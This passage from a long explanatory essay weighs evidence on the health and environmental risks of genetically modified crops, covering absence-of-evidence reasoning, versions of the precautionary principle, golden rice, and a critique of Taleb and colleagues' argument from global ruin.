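The committee combined these trends with chemical analyses, animal studies and livestock records, and "found no differences that implicate a higher risk to human health" from modified foods than from their conventional counterparts. The livestock records ran from 1983 to 2011, when American farm animals moved from conventional feed to mostly modified feed. The animals' health and growth continued to improve steadily. These records cover large numbers of animals that eat a great deal of maize and soya, but farmers slaughter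 most of them young, so diseases that develop slowly would rarely appear.

#### What the trends cannot show

The committee acknowledged weaknesses in its comparison. Doctors changed how they diagnosed autism and coeliac disease, and survey methods changed. The American figures for food allergy came from parents' reports, while the British ones counted hospital admissions. Some cancers take decades to develop, so an increase might not yet have been visible. Another change in American life could have lowered cancer rates enough to hide an increase caused by food.

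Collecting figures from more people would not solve these problems. Suppose a disease strikes 100 in every 100,000 people a year, which makes 300,000 new cases in a country of 300 million. Chance alone would typically change this number by about 550, so an extra 1 percent, or 3,000 cases, would stand out if nothing else changed. But a new blood test or an ageing population can easily change the number of diagnoses by much more than 1 percent. The comparison can therefore detect only large effects.

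Decades of eating modified crops also provide little evidence about individuals. Nobody recorded how much modified food each person ate, so researchers could not compare people who ate a lot of it with people who ate little. Much of the modified maize and soya that people eat has been refined into ingredients such as oil, and highly purified oils contain no detectable intact protein. Thirty years of eating these oils is therefore good evidence about the safety of the oils, but much weaker evidence about the safety of the new proteins.

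Crops modified to tolerate a weedkiller raise a separate question about the weedkiller's safety, because farmers spray more of it on them. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans, while EFSA judged it unlikely to pose a cancer risk. The National Academies noted the disagreement without resolving it. Any harm from glyphosate would be a reason to restrict its use on all crops, but it would also count against modified crops that increase that use.

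The main gap in the research is still the lack of studies in people. In a systematic review published in 2022, Chen Shen and colleagues found about 200 animal studies of modified food but only one trial in people. They judged the risk of bias to be high or unclear in every study. The 2004 committee recommended monitoring for allergies after modified foods went on sale, but its successor found in 2016 that nobody had taken steps to do so.

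### When absence of evidence is evidence

If people would probably have noticed a harm, the lack of reports is evidence against it. If a modified maize caused an illness as severe and unusual as the one from the tryptophan pills, doctors would very likely have seen it by now, so the lack of cases is good evidence that it causes no such illness.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the probability that a food causes a certain harm, before considering the record, and *d* the probability that people would have detected the harm by now if it were real. Assume for simplicity that a harmless food would never raise a convincing false alarm. If nobody has found the harm, its probability becomes

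*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 1,000 foods cause a gross harm, so *p* is 10 percent. If the chance of detection is 80 percent, people would discover 80 of the harmful foods, leaving 20 among the 920 with no sign of harm, or about 2 percent. If the harm is subtle and the chance of detection is 5 percent, people would discover five, leaving 95 among 995, or about 9.5 percent. In that case, the absence of any sign of harm hardly changes the probability that a food is harmful.

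The table shows the result for people who begin with different opinions.

| Initial probability of harm | After a clean record, 80 percent chance of detection | After a clean record, 5 percent chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.95 percent |
| 10 percent | 2.2 percent | 9.5 percent |
| 50 percent | 16.7 percent | 48.7 percent |

This helps explain why the dispute has lasted so long. A defender who starts with a 1 percent probability of harm and a critic who starts with 50 percent should both become much less worried about gross harms. On subtle harms, they can accept the same record and still disagree almost as much as they did in 1996. To resolve that disagreement, they would need to argue about their initial probabilities, using evidence such as how the modification works and how often similar changes have caused trouble.

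More years of eating the same crops would make some harms easier to detect, such as a cancer that takes 30 years to develop, but not necessarily others. A small rise in a common disease may be no easier to detect after 60 years than after 30 if nobody compares people who ate different amounts. Nassim Taleb and others reject any reassurance from past safety when the possible harm is global and irreversible, because a long run of safe years could also come before a disaster.

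The value of *d* also has to be judged separately for each crop. It may be high for severe, fast-acting harms from the insect-resistant maize that people have eaten since the 1990s. It is close to zero for slow-developing diseases from a crop approved last year, even if no harm has been found from older crops.

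## When does an unlisted harm count as a reason for precaution?

A regulator deciding on a new crop cannot wait for decades of experience with it, because that experience comes only from growing and eating it. The precautionary principle is meant for decisions like this, and its supporters often point to past failures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. By the time scientists had established that it caused lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. But people suspected asbestos before scientists proved the harm, whereas nobody suspects an unlisted hazard. It is therefore not obvious that the principle applies to unlisted hazards.

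### Three versions of the principle

The mildest version of the precautionary principle appears in the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. Under the declaration, a government facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. Once researchers had shown that diclofenac killed vultures, this version would have supported restricting similar painkillers before anyone had tested them on the birds. It would not have helped in 1990, because nobody had yet described a threat to vultures.

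In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers this version sensible but close to a truism. He still thinks it is worth stating because nearly a fifth of Americans in a 1998 poll opposed any costly step against global warming until people were sure it was a problem.

A second version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Environmentalists, scientists and officials endorsed it in 1998 after a meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Sunstein points out that its effect depends on what the proposer has to show. If a seed company only has to analyse a crop's composition and feed the crop to rats for 90 days, it can meet the burden, and companies selling in the European Union already do.

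The third version forbids an activity until someone has shown it to be safe. Sunstein quotes the president of Friends of the Earth, who told a US Senate hearing in 2002 that risky activities should not go ahead "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

The legal scholar Richard Stewart, whose classification Sunstein uses, describes one of the versions between these, which requires a margin of safety. Such a margin can protect people from a failure that nobody has described, as it did when the control rods stuck at South Texas. A margin is harder to apply to a staple food such as maize.

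### A burden that nobody can meet

Read strictly, the third version would forbid every new product. To show that no damage will occur, a company would have to show that its hazard list was complete and that every listed hazard had a probability of zero. It cannot show that the list is complete, and by the rule of three, a trial that finds no harm cannot show that a hazard's probability is zero, however large the trial is.

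A supporter could reply that "shows" means "shows to a reasonable standard", as it does in court. The burden can then be met, but the standard has to consist of particular tests for particular harms. A crop that passes them may still have an unlisted hazard, so the third version has in effect become the second, with a stricter set of tests.

In *Precaution and Ethics*, a report for a Swiss government ethics committee, the philosopher Christian Munthe (2017) describes what happens when a regulator keeps asking for more evidence. In his example, a modified crop would need none of the pesticides and artificial fertilisers that are damaging the environment now, but there is a credible chance that it would seriously disrupt ecosystems later. While researchers investigate, the present damage continues. They could always refine the evidence further, so a strict rule of waiting for better evidence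 would let the damage continue for ever. Munthe calls this "moral lunacy", but he thinks it would be just as preposterous to plant the crop everywhere without any precautions.

"The price of precaution" is his term for what people give up by being careful. It includes the money and time spent on research, any harm the precautions cause, and the benefits people miss in the meantime.

### The symmetry objection

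Sunstein's main complaint about strong versions of the precautionary principle is that they lead "in no direction at all". He means rules that require strict regulation whenever a risk to health or the environment is scientifically plausible, even if the evidence is speculative. Approving a modified crop carries such a risk, but so does banning or delaying it if the crop would have made food cheaper or more nutritious. A regulator who applied the rule to all three choices would have to reject them all.

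His other examples have the same structure. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. A government that demands longer drug trials protects patients from bad drugs but also deprives them of good ones. When the United States was considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, the head of its environmental agency warned that the cost could force local water companies to close, and that people would then dig private wells containing even more arsenic.

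A rule that applied only to new products would escape this paradox. The regulator would clearly have to keep the old crop, but the rule's defenders would need a reason for treating that crop more leniently. Sunstein suspects the usual reasons are psychological. People feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, and many believe that nature is benign. He may be right about why the rule is popular, but a preference with a psychological cause can still be justified.

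In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "mere possibility argument" for any argument that moves directly from "A can lead to B" and "B would be bad" to "do not do A". Some of these arguments are sound. For example, if a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly finished pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, it is reasonable to stop him because the gun might be loaded, even if nobody has any reason to think it is.

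People can invent an unlimited number of arguments about unlisted harms, for and against almost anything. Hansson proposes two tests for deciding which to dismiss. The first is whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters as much. The second is whether something equally bad could just as plausibly happen without the action.

The argument that people should not eat a modified maize because it may contain a toxin nobody has thought of does badly on both tests. On the first, the modification might instead remove such a toxin. In a similar known case, insect-resistant maize often contains less of a poison made by moulds, because caterpillars open fewer wounds for the mould to enter. On the second, the conventional maize may also contain an unknown toxin.

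According to Hansson, the original argument loses its force if the opposing possibilities are equally plausible and equally important, but this does not show that people should eat the maize.

The objection can also be put in symbols. Suppose that replacing an old crop with a new one brings a known net benefit *B*. Let *U*ₙ be the average harm to expect from the new crop's unlisted hazards, and *U*ₒ the average harm to expect from the old crop's. A regulator who goes by averages should approve the new crop if

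*B* > *U*ₙ − *U*ₒ

No hazard list can be shown to be complete, so both *U*ₙ and *U*ₒ may be greater than zero. The decision depends on the difference between them, and the incompleteness of lists is no evidence about that difference. If *U*ₙ is 5 and *U*ₒ is 4, in whatever units the regulator uses for harm, the new crop needs a benefit of only slightly more than 1. Critics who say only that modified food might be harmful in unknown ways have given a reason to think that *U*ₙ is 5, but they still need a reason to think that *U*ₒ is lower.

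### Golden rice and the cost of waiting

Sunstein uses golden rice to illustrate what people might lose under a ban on modified crops. White rice contains almost no beta-carotene, the yellow pigment that the body turns into vitamin A, and poor children who eat little else often lack the vitamin. Severe deficiency causes blindness and makes infections such as measles more deadly. In 2000 researchers in Switzerland and Germany announced a rice that used genes from a daffodil and a bacterium to make beta-carotene in the grain.

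Estimates of the harm from vitamin A deficiency vary widely. The World Health Organization has long estimated that 250,000 to 500,000 children go blind from it every year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. An influential 2008 estimate put child deaths from the deficiency at about 600,000 a year. In 2015 Gretchen Stevens and colleagues estimated that it caused about 106,000 in 2013. Part of the fall is probably real, since fewer children were dying of measles and diarrhoea, and part comes from different methods.

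Researchers also disagree about how many of these deaths extra vitamin A would prevent. Early trials suggested that supplements reduced child deaths by about a quarter. A trial of about a million children in northern India, published in 2013, found a reduction of only 4 percent, which could have been due to chance. Critics doubted that as many children had received the capsules as the organisers reported.

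The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that a decade of delay in approving golden rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life in India. They assumed the rice was ready for use from the early 2000s. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover, who studied the project in the Philippines, argued that it was not. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to be of much use, and developers announced a much richer one only in 2005. In 2014 the institute breeding the rice reported that its trial plants yielded less than local varieties. Indian scientists later found that in one version the inserted DNA had interrupted a gene involved in growth, which stunted the plants. Field checks revealed this unintended effect before any farmer had the seed.

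Vitamin A deficiency among young Filipino children fell from about 40 percent in 2003 to 15 percent in 2008 without golden rice. The Philippines approved the rice for farmers to grow in 2021, and an appeals court halted its cultivation in 2024. Approval would not have guaranteed that people ate it. *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026), from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, describes a survey that linked Filipino consumers' acceptance of the rice to communication about it and to whether they expected to find it in shops.

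The number of deaths caused by delay depends heavily on these disputed points. Suppose, as a rough figure, that 100,000 children a year die from the deficiency. If golden rice reached 20 percent of them and saved half of those it reached, a year's delay would lead to 10,000 deaths. If it reached 2 percent and saved a quarter, the delay would lead to 500. Wesseler and Zilberman's figure may well be much too high, but even 500 deaths a year is a lot to accept for protection against a hazard that nobody has described. Opponents would need some specific reason to expect the rice to do more harm than the delay.

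This argument does not apply to every modified crop. Farmers lose money when a soybean that makes weeding cheaper is delayed, but the possible benefit to weigh against an unlisted hazard is much smaller.

### Reasons to worry more about one crop than another

Unlisted hazards are a reason for more precaution with one crop than with another if they are more likely in that crop or would do more damage there. Hansson names three features of serious cases: novelty, effects without limits in space or time, and interference with complex systems that are in balance. Munthe compares methods of changing plants by how far their effects could spread, how long they could last, whether people could reverse them, and how well anyone understands the whole system. Critics of modified crops add that some harms would be hard to detect, and that the people who bear a risk are often not those who profit from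 it.

These considerations give different results for crops that carry a gene from another species (transgenic crops), crops in which a developer has switched off one of the plant's own genes (edited crops), and crops that breeders produced by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals.

#### Novelty

A transgenic crop often contains a protein that people have never eaten. An edited crop usually contains no new protein, although a substance can build up if the plant lacks the enzyme that breaks it down. A mutation-bred crop may have many random DNA changes that nobody has examined.

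Defenders of modified crops emphasize this last point. *Science versus Presumption in Assessing Risk*, a chapter by Henry Miller and Gregory Conko for CEI, an American free-market group, counts about 2,250 mutation-bred varieties that reached the market over half a century without any formal review. It also describes a wheat that contains all of its own chromosomes and all those of a wild grass. Breeders in several countries have made this plant for food and animal feed. No regulator had to review its tens of thousands of added genes, although adding one gene from the same grass in a laboratory would have required lengthy tests.

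The comparison is a fair challenge to the rules, but it doesn't show that the wheat is safe. CEI relies on the long experience of plant breeders, who discard plants with obvious faults. That experience is good evidence about obvious harms but weak evidence about subtle ones, and the same is true for modified crops.

Munthe argues that what matters is how good the information about a technology is, and that its age makes no difference in itself. He thinks people overestimate how well they understand traditional methods. On this view, age is only a rough guide to how much evidence there is. A mutation-bred variety released last year has no record of its own, even though breeders have used the method since the last century.

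#### Scale of exposure

In 1970 about 85 percent of American maize shared a trait called Texas cytoplasm, which made the plants' pollen sterile and saved seed companies the work of removing the male flowers by hand. The trait, which did not come from genetic engineering, also made the maize vulnerable to a new strain of fungus, and farmers lost about 15 percent of the national crop. If a hundred unrelated traits had each been in 1 percent of the maize, an unlisted weakness in one of them would have done little damage.

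Scale is therefore a reason to worry about any trait that a few companies put into most of a staple crop. This includes the most common transgenic traits in soya and maize, and it will include any gene-edited trait that becomes as widely grown.

#### Irreversibility and persistence

Farmers can stop planting a crop that turns out to be harmful, but they may not be able to remove it if it has spread into the wild or passed its genes to a weed. In 2003 a transgenic lawn grass that tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate escaped from a trial in Oregon, and it was still growing wild more than a decade later. Crops that are not transgenic can also pass genes to weeds. Breeders made Clearfield rice, which tolerates another weedkiller, by treating seeds with a mutation-causing chemical. In the southern United States it crossed with weedy rice in the same fields, and some of the weeds became tolerant.

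An edited rice with that trait would presumably do the same. The danger depends on whether the crop can survive or cross with other plants outside the field, and on whether the trait helps the plants there. A maize plant in Iowa has no wild relatives nearby and can hardly survive without a farmer. Munthe thinks genetic modification has some advantage in reversibility because developers can keep early plants isolated in a laboratory, but most of that advantage disappears once they release the crop. Some critics fear losses too large to recover from, and argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis should not apply to them.

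#### Poor detectability

The longer a harm goes unnoticed, the more people it affects. If a crop injures a steady number of people each year, the total is

injuries per year × (years until someone notices + years needed to withdraw the crop)

Suppose a crop injures 10 people a year. If doctors notice the harm after two years and officials take another year to withdraw the crop, it injures 30 people. If nobody notices for 30 years and withdrawal takes another 20, it injures 500.

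Transgenic crops are easier to trace. A laboratory found StarLink maize in taco shells because a DNA test could detect the added gene. A small gene edit can be identical to a natural mutation, so a test may not show whether it came from editing. Mutation-bred varieties are usually not tracked through the food supply.

#### Who gains and who bears the risk

Munthe gives the example of a weedkiller-tolerant crop whose benefits go mainly to the company that sells both the seed and the weedkiller. The risks, such as the spread of resistant weeds, fall on many more people. It is reasonable to demand more evidence when people cannot refuse a risk and gain nothing from it. But Clearfield rice also comes with a matching weedkiller, so the objection applies to this kind of product, whichever method produced it.

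Golden rice is intended to benefit the people who would eat it, which makes the distribution of risks and benefits fairer, though others may still lose. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports that MASIPAG, a Philippine network of farmers, scientists and campaign groups, opposes another modified rice meant to improve nutrition. The network cites health and environmental risks, weak safeguards, and threats to crop diversity and farmers' livelihoods.

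The table compares the three kinds of crop. The breeding method clearly affects how novel a crop is and how easily people can trace it, but in opposite directions. The other differences come mostly from the plant, the trait and how companies sell the crop.

| Consideration | Transgenic crop | Edited crop with a gene switched off | Mutation-bred crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Often a protein new to the diet | Usually no new protein | Many random changes, mostly unexamined |
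| Scale of exposure | Very large for some soya and maize traits | Depends on future sales | Large for some popular varieties |
| Irreversibility and persistence | High for lawn grass, low for maize without wild relatives | Depends on the plant and trait | High for weedkiller-tolerant rice near weedy rice |
| Detectability | Usually easy to trace by its added DNA | May look like a natural mutant | Rarely tracked |
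| Gains and risks | Eaters gain from golden rice, mainly growers and sellers from weedkiller tolerance | Depends on the trait | Depends on the trait |

Munthe insists that an argument from precaution must apply to every similar case. Someone who rejects a transgenic crop because its genes might spread irreversibly should be equally worried about mutation-bred rice. Likewise, anyone who says that large benefits are enough to exempt a crop from safety rules would also have to exempt new medicines. He concludes that regulators should judge all these methods on equal terms, but not that they should abolish the existing rules for modified crops. They could instead examine some conventional crops more closely.

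### Is ignorance a reason in itself?

Many defenders of modified crops reject the demand for proof of safety. Layla Katiraee, a scientist writing for a website that supports crop biotechnology, argues that nobody could prove even water safe (Katiraee (2015), in *Why no one will ever “prove that GMOs are safe”*). A study finding that people in San Francisco who drink tap water have no more breast cancer than other Americans would add to the evidence on one disease but leave every other question open. She says safety is always relative to an alternative, so the sensible question is whether a modified crop is riskier than its conventional counterpart.

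She also holds that whoever claims a harm must supply the evidence. She borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a teapot orbiting the Sun, too small for any telescope to see. People don't have to take the teapot seriously just because nobody can disprove that it exists.

Russell's teapot is a good answer to someone who asserts without evidence that modified maize causes autism, but it is less useful for deciding how much testing a new food should have. Scientists demand strong evidence before they accept a claim because a false one can mislead later research. A regulator also has to consider the consequences of missing a real harm, and may reasonably act on weaker evidence. Tomasik argues in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* that placing a heavy burden of proof on either side can lead to extreme conclusions. He prefers to weigh expected benefits and harms evenly, and thinks this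 still justifies great caution about new technologies that could transform the world.

Katiraee attributes the lack of certain long-term studies to ordinary incentives rather than a conspiracy. Funding bodies want a plausible mechanism and a good chance of a positive result, and researchers do not want to spend years finding nothing. She admits that this approach may miss harms that nobody yet understands. Her explanation is convincing, but it also makes the absence of bad results less reassuring. Her best reply is that research money is limited, and that scientists will probably find more real dangers by following up plausible suspicions.

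The sociologist Brian Wynne and the policy researcher Andy Stirling want experts to be more open about what they do not know. Wynne studied sheep farmers in the hills of Cumbria, where rain deposited radioactive caesium after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Officials restricted sheep sales and expected the problem to last about three weeks, but the last restrictions ended in 2012. Their scientists had relied on the behaviour of caesium in clay soils, which bind it, but in the peaty soil of the hills the grass kept absorbing it. Wynne also criticised the scientists for presenting an assumption about soil as settled knowledge. The farmers, who knew their land was different, stopped believing them.

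Wynne and several colleagues later ran discussion groups about modified crops in five European countries. Participants rarely asked for zero risk, although officials often thought the public wanted it. The participants assumed there would be surprises, and they wanted to know who was watching for them and who would be responsible if something went wrong.

Stirling distinguishes ignorance, in which people do not know all the possible outcomes, from ambiguity, in which they disagree about which outcomes matter or how to compare them. He objects when experts reduce either to a single figure for risk. Stirling (2016) complains that critics of the precautionary principle often give little attention to the form it takes in practice. This criticism partly applies to Sunstein's paradox, which concerns a much stricter rule than the one in the Rio Declaration, though Sunstein acknowledges the difference.

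Stirling and Sue Mayer, a critic of substantial equivalence, tried out an alternative by asking a dozen specialists with different views to compare modified oilseed rape with other ways of growing the crop, including organic farming. Each specialist chose criteria, scored the options under favourable and unfavourable assumptions, and weighted the criteria. The rankings differed considerably, and the method showed which assumptions caused the differences. Because the specialists asked the same questions about every option, they could take ignorance into account without counting it only against the modified crop.

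Disclosing ignorance usefully is hard. A label warning of unknown hazards would be true of every food, but if it appeared only on modified food, shoppers would reasonably take it to mean that other food had none. A more informative statement would name the tests that nobody has done. For a particular maize, it might say that the longest animal study lasted 90 days, that no trial involved people, and that nobody is monitoring allergies among those who eat it. Shoppers and regulators could then ask for the same details about conventional maize, and would often find that nobody had tested it.

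## Does the risk of irreversible global harm justify a ban on modified crops?

Anyone who cites unlisted hazards as a reason to treat modified crops more strictly than others has to explain why surprises from them would be more likely or worse. Nassim Taleb and four co-authors, Rupert Read, Raphael Douady, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam, offered an explanation in a working paper, *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They argued that a mistake with these crops could harm the whole world, and that nobody might be able to undo it. Their argument runs roughly like this:

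1. Some losses are ruin, meaning that whoever suffers them can never recover. A gambler who has lost everything cannot go on playing, and an extinct species does not come back.
2. Anyone who keeps taking a small chance of ruin will almost certainly be ruined in the end.
3. If ruin is global and permanent, the loss is infinite. Cost-benefit analysis then fails, because no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of an infinite loss.
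4. Modified crops can spread uncontrollably and cross with wild plants, and nearly everyone eats food that contains them. Any harm they cause could therefore be global.
5. Conventional breeders make small changes, and the bad ones die out locally. Genetic engineers make larger changes that skip this long trial, so their mistakes could be far worse.
6. People who propose a modified crop must therefore prove that it is harmless, and until they do, governments should severely limit its use.

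None of these steps mentions a toxin, an allergen or any other hazard. The omission is deliberate. *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (2014), a reply to a biologist who had asked for evidence, states that "we do not need evidence of harm". It compares the argument to a probability expert's study of roulette, which doesn't require asking a carpenter how to build the wheel. That is true of an ideal wheel with known odds, but someone who suspects that a real wheel is biased should probably ask the carpenter. The first three steps concern mathematics and decision-making, but biologists can check the claims that crops spread uncontrollably and that breeding is safer, because these are about plants.

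### Thin tails, fat tails and nuclear power

The authors want to reserve the precautionary principle for harms that are both global and "fat-tailed". The tail of a distribution is the part that describes extreme cases. Men's heights have thin tails. If the average is 175 centimetres and the standard deviation is 7, about one man in 740 is taller than 196 centimetres, but only about one in a billion is taller than 217, which is twice as far from the average.

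With a fat tail, extreme cases become rarer much more slowly. Suppose one fire in 1,000 costs more than $1 million. If the tail is fat enough, one in 2,000 costs more than $2 million, and one in a million costs more than $1 billion. An appendix to the paper gives a formal test. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two independent losses from the same distribution. The tail is fat if, as *x* grows,

P(*X*₁ + *X*₂ > *x*) / P(*X*₁ > *x*) → 2

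When losses have fat tails and two of them add up to an enormous total, one almost always accounts for nearly all of it. Two people with a combined fortune of $10 billion, for example, are probably one billionaire and one person of ordinary means, whereas two men whose heights add up to four metres are probably both about two metres tall. A long run of ordinary years therefore gives little evidence of how bad the worst year to come will be.

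The table shows how Taleb and colleagues would treat each combination.

| | Local harm | Harm that could affect the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Take calculated risks |
| Fat tails | Manage the risk rigorously | Apply the precautionary principle |

They do not apply the principle to nuclear power on a small scale. A meltdown can do great damage, but researchers have studied the danger extensively, and a limited number of reactors cannot harm the whole planet. They would apply it if nuclear power grew so large that its harms were no longer local. Modified crops, they say, carry a systemic risk even in small amounts. (Taleb disclosed that a nuclear industry body had paid him for lectures in 2011.)

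In *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, a letter to Nature Biotechnology, Tagliabue (2015) found this comparison bewildering. He thought it would have made more sense to compare radioactive pollution with weaponised microbes. The distinction is reasonable, because something that reproduces can spread from a small beginning and a reactor can't. But how far it spreads depends on the organism, and a maize plant is much less like a plague bacterium than the argument for a ban requires.

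### How small chances of ruin add up

Suppose each exposure to some danger carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin. If the exposures are independent, the chance of ruin after *n* of them is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

| Number of exposures | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 percent |
| 100 | 1 percent |
| 1,000 | 9.5 percent |
| 10,000 | 63 percent |
| 100,000 | More than 99.99 percent |

A risk too small to notice in one exposure can become almost certain with enough repetition. But it matters whether there are ten exposures or 100,000, and it is unclear what counts as one exposure to a modified crop. If a variety of maize has a hidden flaw that could cause a disaster, it had the flaw in its first season. Planting it for another ten years gives the flaw more time to do damage, but it is not equivalent to planting ten new varieties chosen at random.

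The risk from each new modification is closer to being independent of the others. If companies released 500 modified crops, each with an independent one in 10,000 chance of ending civilisation, the total chance would be about 5 percent, which would be intolerable. The case for a ban therefore doesn't depend on ruin being certain, but it does depend on some reason to think the chance per crop is anywhere near one in 10,000. If it is one in a billion, the total for 500 crops is about one in two million.

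Past safety cannot show which figure is right. By the rule of three, 30 years without a global disaster exclude only yearly rates above about 10 percent. Taleb and colleagues call inferring safety from a few survived attempts the "Russian roulette fallacy", and they are correct about very rare disasters.

#### When ruin never becomes certain

Ruin becomes certain only if the exposures continue without end and their chances do not shrink fast enough. Let *p*₁ be the chance of ruin in the first year, *p*₂ the chance in the second year if there was no ruin in the first, and so on. The chance of escaping for ever is

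(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

This is never less than 1 − (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + …). So if the yearly chances add up to a small number, ruin will probably never happen. Suppose the chance is one in 10,000 in the first year and halves every year after that. The sum is

1/10,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2/10,000

The chance of surviving forever is therefore at least 99.98 percent. Even if the risk took 40 years to halve, the total risk would be less than 0.6 percent.

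A slower decline in the yearly risk may not be enough to prevent eventual ruin. If the chance of ruin is one in 10,000 in the first year, half that in the second, a third of the original chance in the third and so on, the sum of the chances grows without limit and ruin is eventually certain. But the number of years before ruin becomes 63 percent likely has more than 4,300 digits, so that certainty can matter very little in practice.

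Engineers reduce the risk of losing a rocket by learning from explosions, but, as Taleb and colleagues point out, nobody learns from an extinction. People can reduce the risk of global ruin only by learning from smaller failures or by understanding the danger well enough to prevent it without any failure.

Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, gives an example that supports the concern about global connections. Someone stores data on hard drives that each have a 50 percent chance of failing in any year. The owner starts with one drive, adds another in a separate place each year, and replaces any that fail from the surviving copies. The data then have about a 29 percent chance of lasting forever. But if a single event could destroy all the drives at once, and its yearly chance never falls, the data will eventually be lost, however many copies there are.

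Humanity already faces risks of irreversible global harm, such as the impact of a giant comet. If the yearly chance of any such event stays constant, ruin is certain in the long run, with or without modified crops. A government can still reduce the risk over the next century, but to do so it has to compare how much risk each choice adds or removes.

### What follows if the loss is infinite

Taleb and colleagues measure a harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts, which makes permanent destruction infinite. Infinity times any probability above zero is still infinity, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin counts as just as bad as a 50 percent chance.

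The neurologist Steven Novella rejects this in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014). He imagines an experiment that could produce cheap, clean fusion power but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a black hole that swallows the Earth. He would go ahead. Ordinary arithmetic supports him if the loss is finite. Eight billion people times one in a trillion is 0.008 expected deaths. Counting a thousand future people for each person alive today raises the figure to eight, and clean power would probably save far more than eight lives.

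The loss from human extinction may well be finite. A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog argued that the total welfare of everyone who will ever live is probably finite, so extinction could remove only a finite amount. Extinction would still be worse than any other disaster, but a government could weigh it against other considerations.

If the loss is infinite, the rule also forbids banning modified crops, because a ban has some tiny probability of leaving the world without the one plant that could have stopped a famine and a nuclear war over food. This is the symmetry objection again, with an infinite loss on both sides. Forrester (2019), in *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper*, borrows a similar argument from the physicist David Deutsch. People's present knowledge may contain mistakes that could destroy civilisation, and they can correct those mistakes only by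 learning new things. Forrester's example is the Black Death, a natural plague that killed 30 to 60 percent of Europe's population. Knowing how to alter genes might help to stop the next such plague.

Taleb and colleagues answer that adding something new to a system is more dangerous than removing something. Nature has survived trillions of small variations, which they consider an enormous statistical record. That record is some evidence of safety, but it is biased because no one would exist to observe a planet where nature had failed. Tegmark and Bostrom found the same flaw in a safety argument for a particle collider. A ban also wouldn't return us to nature, because farmers now feed eight billion people with artificial fertiliser and global trade, which have a much shorter record.

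#### Attempts to repair the arithmetic

*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) uses the hyperreal numbers, a system with more than one infinity, in which 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals an infinite number called ω and 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω. It can therefore rank options that ordinary arithmetic treats as equally infinite. Suppose ruin is a loss of ω, planting a crop carries a two in a million chance of ruin, and banning it carries a one in a million chance. The expected losses are 0.000002ω and 0.000001ω, so the ban is better. If the chances were reversed, planting would be better. Finite benefits would matter only if the chances were equal or infinitely close. Under this method, the choice depends on which option has the smaller chance of ruin, and Taleb and colleagues don't estimate either chance.

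Some philosophers avoid infinities by ranking catastrophes above all other losses, as a dictionary puts every word beginning with A before every word beginning with B. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, objects that such a rule can lead to paralysis, or allow a person to choose one option over a second, the second over a third, and then the third over the first.

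Munthe argues in *The Black Hole Challenge* (2019) that if a possible catastrophe matters more than anything else, it is always worth spending more to investigate it, so the first one anybody thinks of could absorb all the money in the world. He compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should practise religion because even a small chance of eternal torment outweighs everything else. Olle Häggström replied that the evidence for some catastrophes is better than the evidence for any particular hell. Munthe thinks this reply leaves open how much evidence is enough, and that any threshold looks arbitrary.

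On their project page, *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb and colleagues deny that their argument is related to Pascal's wager. They also reject the idea that people should never scratch their noses in case doing so starts a chain of events that ends life on Earth, since nature has survived countless disturbances of that size. This is sensible, but it means they too dismiss some chances of ruin as negligible. To argue against a crop, they then have to show that it could more plausibly cause ruin than scratching a nose could, and that depends on biology.

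### Could a crop harm the whole world?

Tagliabue denies that any plant, modified or not, can spread uncontrollably across the planet. The Daily Maverick opinion column *Why Nassim Taleb's anti-GMO position is nonsense* (2019) explains that breeders have selected crops to grow on farms, and most do badly in the wild. The Parrott Lab, a crop genetics group, adds that no plant species grows everywhere. Breeders have to adapt each variety to the local temperature, day length and soil, which takes many more genes than anyone has ever seen move between plants.

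When Charles asked for evidence of uncontrolled spread, Taleb and colleagues cited a report on modified plants that had escaped from cultivation. Modified plants do escape and can persist for years, as the lawn grass in Oregon has, but a persistent weed in one region is far less serious than the end of civilisation.

Charles had also asked what mechanism could carry harm around the world. The reply was that bank failures, power cuts and epidemics differ in detail but all spread through connections, and that trade now connects distant ecosystems. The comparison is useful because it suggests looking for the connections that could spread harm, such as debts between banks or infections passed from person to person. With crops, the main connections are pollen, seed and the decisions of farmers and seed companies. All of these can be studied, and for many crops pollen and seed do not travel far.

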